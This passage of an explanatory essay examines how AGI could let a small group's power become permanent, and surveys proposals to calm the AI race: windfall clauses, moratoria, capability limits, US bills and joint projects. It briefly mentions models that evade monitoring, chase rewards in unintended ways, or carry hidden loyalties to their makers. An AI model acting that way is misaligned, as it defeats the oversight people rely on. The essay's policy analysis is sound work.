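Warnings about power concentration can also backfire. If each side believes the other is trying to take over, enmity (in the race models' sense) rises, and each has more reason to move first. OpenAI's founders, for example, feared a dictatorship under Google and responded by creating another company to race against it.

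## Whether concentrated power could become permanent

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years before a Vietnamese invasion removed them. If a small group used AGI to take power, the harm would depend heavily on whether anything could remove that group. *Lock-in* is the usual name for a situation that stays very hard to reverse for a very long time.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in more exactly in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was very uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests that nobody could change things. In some of the cases that worry him most, the rulers could change course whenever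 they liked but never would. He prefers *persistent path-dependence*, where an event that could easily have gone differently has effects that last for much of civilisation's future.

A regime can be locked in even if its values are not. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but it dropped much of Mao's programme after he died. Values can also outlast the regime that imposed them, as religions often have. Even if nobody ruled the world, a distribution of resources could be locked in if defending territory was always much easier than seizing it, because each owner would keep roughly what they started with.

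### What has ended past autocracies

In extracts from his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by luck. He thinks how long they last depends mainly on succession. For example, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to adopt markets after Mao.

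Yet a dictator's death rarely brings down the regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when leaders left in other ways. This is partly because insecure rulers seldom last long enough to die in office. Dictators who died in office had ruled for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for the rest, according to Good Authority. Frantz told Meduza (2023) that even dictatorships built around one person survive the leader's death about 80 per cent of the time.

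The risk still adds up over repeated successions. If each one carried a 13 per cent chance of collapse, a regime would have only an even chance of surviving five. A successor can also keep the regime but abandon its aims, as Deng Xiaoping did after Mao. An end to ageing would remove both dangers, so it would probably do even more to preserve a dictator's values than to preserve the regime.

Coups have historically been the most common way for autocrats to lose power, according to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*. Many coups only replace one member of the ruling group with another. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies led to a change of regime. Obedient AI soldiers would protect a dictator from the generals, but they would do less to prevent conflict within a ruling council, because its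 members could still fight over who gave the orders.

Popular revolts caused 4 per cent of autocrats' exits during the Cold War, 12 per cent afterwards and a quarter from 2010 to 2012. AI could make revolts much harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) expects governments to use it to find dissenters in vast amounts of data, and Kulveit and colleagues add that a state might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. MacAskill also argues that most new minds after AGI would probably be AI systems, and that their makers would choose what those systems wanted. A dictator would not need to watch subjects who had all been designed to approve of the regime.

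*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure because police can't frighten an AI agent into confessing, such agents may break the law unpredictably, and automation will leave many citizens redundant and angry. This is a good reason to doubt that a government with unreliable AI could keep power for long. But if the AI obeyed the government, angry citizens whose work was no longer needed would have little to bargain with.

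Foreign enemies would be harder to remove. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than 13 years because other countries defeated it. Rivals also create what Caplan calls the totalitarian dilemma. A country that closes itself off falls behind them, but opening up exposes its future leaders to ideas that weaken their faith in the system. The Soviet Union suffered from both problems. AGI might ease the dilemma by letting a closed economy innovate without free-thinking citizens. A world government would escape it because it would have no rivals.

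*Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examines every transition to democracy since 1800 and finds that more than two-thirds happened because rulers made mistakes, such as calling an election they went on to lose, and not because they chose to share power. A superintelligent adviser would prevent many such mistakes if the ruler listened to it.

To last indefinitely, a regime has to escape all of these dangers. Suppose that five separate causes each have a 1 per cent chance of ending it in any year. It will last about 20 years on average. If AGI removes four of them, the average rises to 100 years, which is long but not permanent. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the combined risk from all causes would have to be no more than about one in ten million a year.

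### How AGI could preserve a set of goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such low risks are technically possible. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. MacAskill explains the argument by imagining a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent.

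The dominant power would first have to record what it wanted. A written constitution leaves out most of what its authors meant, but an AI that understood them well could answer questions about cases they had never considered. The power could store copies of that AI in many places, and computers could compare the copies and repair any damage. If there were nine copies, and each had a 1 per cent chance every year of getting a particular binary digit wrong, the chance that the majority would get it wrong in a given year would be about one in 80 million.

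The AI would then need the power to enforce the constitution. It might run the country itself, or the government might train every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AI. The robots would also stop anyone from building machines with other loyalties.

The goals of an AI that keeps learning might slowly change, so the institution would reload the original from storage and have it check the current version. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

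The system could still fail or end. If the first AI had subtly wrong goals, the copies would preserve the mistake. A stronger outside force could destroy the institution, although keeping copies far apart would protect it from most natural disasters. The goals might also require it to stop, for example if the constitution called for a new vote every 50 years.

A regime could acquire all of this over time. MacAskill describes a *lock-in escape velocity*, at which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for 20 more, then 40, and so on. If the risk of losing power were 10 per cent in the first period and halved in each later one, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of ruling for ever. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent, they would still have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. The events that determine whether a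 regime becomes permanent could therefore happen long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

Permanent power depends on each period of security leading to a longer one. This did not happen for past dictators, who grew old and had to trust other people. MacAskill argues that AGI could remove both limits. He also expects inventions that upset the existing order to become rarer once people have discovered most of what there is to discover.

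### Where the argument could fail

The economist Robin Hanson thinks concentrated power could become permanent only if a single power with stable values took over everywhere. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), he writes that only a very sudden intelligence explosion seems remotely able to cause this, and he doubts that one will happen. If he is right, the evidence that AI leads last only months is also evidence against permanent concentration.

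MacAskill argues that a country could lock in its own regime without ruling anyone else, and could keep its share of world power if defence stayed easier than attack. Its citizens would still live under a permanent regime. But a regime with rivals would have to compete with them, and rules that never changed might seriously handicap it.

Storing an AI's goals perfectly also does not settle how they apply to new situations. A constitution from 1787 that guaranteed "the people" a right would not settle whether a digital copy of a person counted. The stored AI would give an answer, but nobody could have checked it in advance, and two copies might disagree if they had learned different facts. Letting the AI keep learning might cause it to drift from its original goals, but without learning it would understand the world less and less. Having the original AI supervise its successor helps only while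 the original can understand what the successor is doing.

The first ruler might also change their mind, and one who lived for 1,000 years would have a long time to do so. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could give up power or reflect carefully on how to use it. He doesn't expect this, because people who seize power are more likely than most to be narcissistic or cruel, and a dictator never has to listen to critics. Some people might even alter their own minds so that they could never lose faith in a party or religion.

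Nobody has a good record of predicting politics a century ahead, let alone a million years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own case that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill thinks the turbulence of the past proves little, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The analogy shows that a turbulent process can settle, but it doesn't show that history is such a process.

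Published estimates vary widely. In Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. His figure is much larger partly because it also covers lasting effects that are good, or that involve no dictator.

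All these estimates concern extremely long periods, but a regime that lasted 80 years would be permanent for nearly everyone alive when it began. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for almost that long without AGI. The case that AGI could help a dictatorship last a lifetime is therefore much stronger than the case that it could help one last a million years, and even a lifetime is long enough to frighten a rival.

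### Whether some lock-in would be good

Democracies already try to make some things permanent. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. MacAskill suggests that the American founders could end up shaping the very long-term future if the United States leads in superintelligence and builds their liberal principles into institutions that AGI enforces.

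AGI could also address the commitment problem by making treaties binding. Two countries might train all their military and police AI to uphold an agreement, and inspect each other's systems to confirm it. But inspectors would need to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which researchers can't yet do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the same technology would let a country commit itself irrevocably to a threat, such as retaliating for an attack even if doing so would hurt the country itself.

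The main danger of trying to lock in good values is that the designers may be wrong about what is good. The US Constitution of 1787 barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. If the founders had had a machine that could enforce their wishes forever, they might have made that restriction permanent. MacAskill raises the possibility that moral progress, like scientific progress, depends on new generations replacing old ones. If so, even well-meaning people could end moral progress by designing successors who agreed with them.

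Locking in ways of correcting mistakes, such as elections and free speech, is therefore safer than locking in particular answers. But a majority could vote to abolish even these, so some permanent limits may be worth their drawbacks. An agreement between countries could also expire after 20 years unless both sides renewed it.

Caplan worries that fear of disaster will lead people to build the wrong permanent institution. He considers world government the greatest political danger because it would remove the competitors that have always limited totalitarian rule, and he thinks unification could be a greater threat than the problems it was meant to solve. He also wrote in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over any of this.

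### How the prospect of permanence feeds the race

A government has much more to lose if it expects the winner of the AI race to rule forever than if it can hope to recover from defeat. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. They consider this fear reasonable, although they reject the race.

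The break-even formula for a single developer shows how much the expected duration matters. Suppose that each year under a rival's rule would be worth half as much to someone as a year after their own side's victory, and that life would return to normal if the rival fell. With even odds of winning and a 10 per cent risk of disaster if the rival wins, the largest risk this person should accept is:

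| How long the rival would rule | If the person cares about the next 50 years | If the person cares about the next 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20% | 11% |
| The whole period | 40% | 40% |

People who care about the distant future should be the least willing to gamble to avoid a temporary defeat, but as willing as anyone else to avoid a permanent one that way. A small chance of permanence has much less effect. If the rival had a 10 per cent chance of ruling for the whole period and would otherwise fall after 20 years, the figures in the first row would rise only to 22 and 13 per cent. A much larger gamble would be justified only for someone who was fairly confident that the rival's rule would last, or who thought it would be far worse than this example assumes.

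The value of winning also rises. MacAskill points out that rulers who could live indefinitely would have a self-interested reason to make their power last. If this doubled the value of victory in the 50-year case while a rival's victory was permanent, the acceptable risk would be 64 per cent.

Permanence also makes a preventive attack more tempting. In the earlier bargaining example, two countries shared something worth 100 a year for ten years, and the weaker one was better off waiting if each side would lose 450 by fighting. If the prize lasted for 100 years, those losses would be small by comparison, and attacking would be worth 4,550 on average to the weaker country, compared with at most 145 for waiting.

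A winner with good intentions would face a similar pressure. MacAskill notes that failing to lock in one's values might seem reckless if a fascist regime could take over later. Rivals who expected the winner to reason this way would have little reason to believe its promises to share power, even if it meant them at the time.

For ordinary citizens, however, the prospect of permanence should also make their own side's victory less attractive. Suppose that victory carried a 30 per cent chance of permanent rule by a few people at home, and citizens thought this as bad as permanent rule by the rival. The risk they should accept would then fall from 40 to 33 per cent. A leader who expected to be one of those few people would not have this reason to hold back.

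## Proposals to shrink the prize or the fear of losing

Leaders who expect to rule for ever if they win and to lose everything if they don't will rarely slow down just because someone asks them to. The main proposals for a safer race therefore try to change what they expect. Some would share out the winnings or the control of the result, while others would slow every racer at once or limit what a winner could do. Each needs somebody's consent, and each works only if outsiders can check that people are keeping their word:

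| Proposal | Who must agree | What outsiders must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pledge part of any enormous profits | Every leading developer | The winner's accounts, and whether it pays |
| Countries stop work on superintelligence | At least the United States and China | Chips, training runs and research |
| Developers stay below common capability limits | Every leading developer, or their governments | How capable unreleased models are |
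| Countries build AGI together | All the partner governments | Whether anyone runs a rival project |
| Companies sell every model they use themselves | A government with power over the leader | Which models employees use |
| Companies train AI to put the law above its owner | A government with power over the leader | How the company trained the AI |

### Sharing the winnings

The best-known plan for sharing profits is the *windfall clause*, which *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) describes as a promise by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large profits. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. Under the suggested scale, a company would give nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half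 of anything above that. A company that made $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profit.

The promise is cheap when the windfall is unlikely. If a company had a 1 per cent chance of making that much every year from 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing would cost it about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to Mark Zuckerberg's 2005 Facebook stock options, which looked reasonable when the company granted them and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

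O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that the clause could also make the race safer. They add two numbers to the 2013 race model. The *pledge*, τ (tau), is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. *Donation enmity*, *d*, is how bad it is for a company if the money goes to the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity. Companies then behave as though the enmity between them were

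effective enmity = *e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

Suppose *e* is 0.8, *d* is 0.2 and the winner gives away half the prize. The winner's outcome is worth 0.9 to it, with 0.5 from the half it keeps and 0.4 from the half it donates. The loser's outcome is worth 0.5, with 0.1 from the winner's half and 0.4 from the donation. Without the clause, the loser's outcome would be worth 0.2. The gap between winning and losing therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by the winner's 0.9 gives an effective enmity of 0.44.

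For two companies that can see each other's capabilities, with μ at 1, the model gives these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 59% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 55% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 38% | 0.43 |
| All of it | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Companies do better by giving more away, because this lowers the risk of a disaster in which they would lose the whole prize. But this depends on their liking the causes. If they minded the donation as much as a rival's victory (*d* = 0.8), pledging half would reduce the risk only to 52 per cent and lower each company's payoff to 0.19.

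The 10 per cent row is the closest to O'Keefe and colleagues' scale. Under that scale, a company earning $200 billion a year would owe less than $1 billion, and even a company that earned the entire output of the world would give away only 47 per cent. A clause would have to require much larger payments to calm the race.

Sharing would also have to cover whatever makes developers want to win. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize like money, but if a founder partly wants to be first, a donation can't share that part of the prize with the runner-up.

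To reassure companies afraid to sign alone, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has joined. One Chinese start-up could then block it by refusing. They also find that companies rarely want to leave once they learn how capable everyone is. In the example with half the prize pledged, the leader would prefer no clause only if it would have chosen a safety level above 0.9 anyway. This happens in about 8 per cent of races, which unfortunately are those in which the leader is furthest ahead.

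This result concerns only companies that are still racing. Once a company has won safely, its promise brings it no further benefit, and in the example it would gain by breaking the promise and keeping the full 1 instead of 0.9. Bova and colleagues accept that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If each company thought the winner had only a 40 per cent chance of paying, a pledge of half would have the same effect as a pledge of a fifth, and the risk would be 52 per cent instead of 38.

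A company can also drop such a promise long before it has to pay. OpenAI's 2019 structure capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and gave anything above that to its nonprofit parent. The company abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025.

A tax would be harder to escape, but it would need a political majority, and most governments spend tax revenue at home. *Democratising AI* (2023) also raises the concern that taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories earned monopoly profits. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund that would invest in AI companies and pay the returns to every American, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal-scale policy overhaul to prepare America for superintelligence*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune, in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), that the paper proposing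 the fund was a real improvement on earlier ones, but he also pointed to lobbying led by OpenAI executives.

Such a fund could make ordinary Americans less dependent on a few owners. It would not make an American victory more acceptable to China, because it would pay only Americans. It also matters who manages the money, since a winning company that promised its fortune to a foundation run by the company's own founders would give up very little power.

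### A verified moratorium

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the statement. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a reason not to stop alone, but whether the two countries could stop together depends heavily on whether each could see what the other was doing.

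Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work. They argue that past inspections worked when the forbidden project was easy to tell apart from civilian work and the economy did not depend on it, and they expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. This was easier to believe when they wrote in 2024. The companies now closest to superintelligence also sell AI to ordinary businesses, and could train a superintelligence in the same data centres as their commercial models.

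Inspectors would find chips and computing power easiest to measure. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a ban on training runs above that size would have missed them. The computing power needed for a given level of performance has also been falling by about two-thirds each year. If this continued, a limit set at a tenth of what AGI requires would keep AGI out of reach for only about two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research, which is much harder to inspect.

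A failed moratorium could concentrate power more than the race it replaced. If everyone else stopped for two years while a secret project with a six-month lead kept working at its usual pace, its lead would grow to two and a half years. Countries could threaten to sabotage such a project, but they would need to detect it first.

Successful enforcement also carries a risk of concentrating power. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reports that in 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, an agency that could inspect every data centre would be a valuable prize for a would-be dictator, so several governments would need to share control of it.

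### Agreed limits on capability

The same 2023 note suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that by October 2026, limits on how smart a model may become were a major topic at The Curve, a conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman made the idea more specific in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. The proposal is partly meant to keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, but it gives no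 figure for the first limit and doesn't say who would enforce it.

OpenAI's preferred metric is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that ordinary benchmarks become useless once models master them, while perplexity has stayed informative for years. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8.

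Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and can make a model much more capable. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models:

| Model | Logarithm of perplexity (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
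|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only the first stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. He would combine several checks, including capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the companies.

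Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text and scoring them per letter. The evaluator would need access to unreleased models, because a limit that covered only public models would encourage companies to withhold their strongest ones.

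Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit, but they don't discredit the idea of a shared limit. If every leading company stopped at the same level, those behind could catch up and no lead would keep growing. The leader therefore has the most to lose by agreeing. Publishing the figures is also risky, because in the 2013 race model, companies that learn they are close together cut their precautions.

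### Waiting periods and the bills in Congress

A law could instead slow the feedback that might cause an intelligence explosion. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. If each generation had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, a developer could complete only about four cycles a year, however fast its AI worked. But the developer might respond by making each generation a larger improvement, and older models could continue the research during the wait.

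Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, and the newsletter Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what qualifies. The newsletter makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's decision to delay its next large training run by at least six weeks, since nobody outside the company saw the original date. A legal rule with independent inspectors would meet both objections.

Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei describes his proposals as the minimum for a federal law and opposes broadly overriding state laws. Mowshowitz doubts that good management and moderate caution would be enough, and notes that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example also draws others into the race.

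By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how far they would change the race:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company could still gain by doing less safety work than its rivals.
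- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This removes some of the reward for rushing to market, but a company could still use an unapproved model internally.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at twice the earlier pace that is enough time for three years' worth of progress.

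A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright.

A binding law could solve the problem of trust between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, since none of them could gain by breaking it unless they avoided detection. It would not bind Chinese developers, so a long American delay would still need an agreement with China or a large enough lead over it. The bills would also give the executive branch power over which models exist. A president could use that power to block a critic's company and approve a friend's, so courts and Congress would need to be able to review the regulator's decisions.

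### Building AGI together

If rivals owned the first AGI jointly, they would not have to fear losing to each other. Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a single international project, including the Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested in 2023. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to build advanced AI, so its members would have to enforce a moratorium on everyone else.

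Suppose winning is worth 100 to each of two countries, second place is worth 20, disaster is worth 0, and a race carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster. A joint project would be worth 60 to each if it succeeded, with a 10 per cent risk of disaster. Joining is worth 54, while racing is worth 48 to a country with an even chance of winning. But a country that puts its chance of winning above about 59 per cent would expect to do better by racing, and so should refuse to join. Both countries could easily be that confident, and if one is already ahead, its confidence might be justified.

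The partners would also need protection from each other. If the project ran in one country, its government could send soldiers to the data centre and take everything. The partners could divide the hardware and the access keys so that neither could run the system alone, but then either could halt the work by refusing to cooperate. Each would also want to know that its partner had no secret copy of the system.

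Like a national merger, a joint project would remove the rivals that could check it. It would leave none anywhere in the world, so safeguards against a coup would matter even more.

William MacAskill proposed in 2026 that countries hold an international convention to govern an intelligence explosion. Governments would find it easier to promise to meet than to agree in advance on who should own what. But they would have to recognise when an intelligence explosion had begun, which outsiders could not do without access to the leading companies. The leader would also have to keep its promise to negotiate just as its bargaining position was improving fastest. A binding pause during the talks would help, provided other countries could verify it. A convention could concentrate power further if a few powerful governments used it to divide control among themselves.

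### Limiting what the winner can do

Other proposals would let someone win but make the victory less dangerous. Cotra suggests a law requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. Rivals could then use the leader's superhuman AI for their own research, and governments could use it to defend themselves.

A company could get around the rule by charging a price nobody could pay or by reserving most of its chips for its own work, so inspectors would have to check prices and capacity as well as which models were on sale. "Anyone" would also include criminals and hostile governments. If a model was too dangerous to sell, the company would have to stop using it too. That would prevent companies from secretly stockpiling powerful AI, but it could also stop them from studying a dangerous model to make it safer, unless the law made an exception for such research. Companies that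 wanted to keep a powerful model to themselves would then likely claim they were studying its safety.

Shorter leads also leave less time for safety. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, if enmity is 0.8, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. If compulsory sales halved its lead, its safety level would fall to 0.25 unless enmity halved as well. Cotra sees the same tension in trying to keep several companies level, and doubts that anyone could keep them level precisely. Compulsory sales are therefore a better defence against rule by one company than against loss of control.

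Cotra's other suggestion is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them to do otherwise. A third party would check compliance with both rules. To check this one, it would have to inspect the training process, because nobody yet knows how to rule out a hidden loyalty by testing the finished model.

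AI that obeyed the law would protect people only as well as the law did. In a dictatorship it would serve the dictator. In a democracy, a president with a compliant legislature could change the law first and then order the AI to enforce it. Developers could reduce this danger by training AI to refuse to help cancel elections or remove judges, even if a new law allowed it. But the company that wrote those exceptions would then be deciding which laws its AI could ignore, so legislators and courts should have a say in them.

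The requirement would also do little to reassure a foreign rival. An American AI that scrupulously followed American law could still help fight a lawful war against China.
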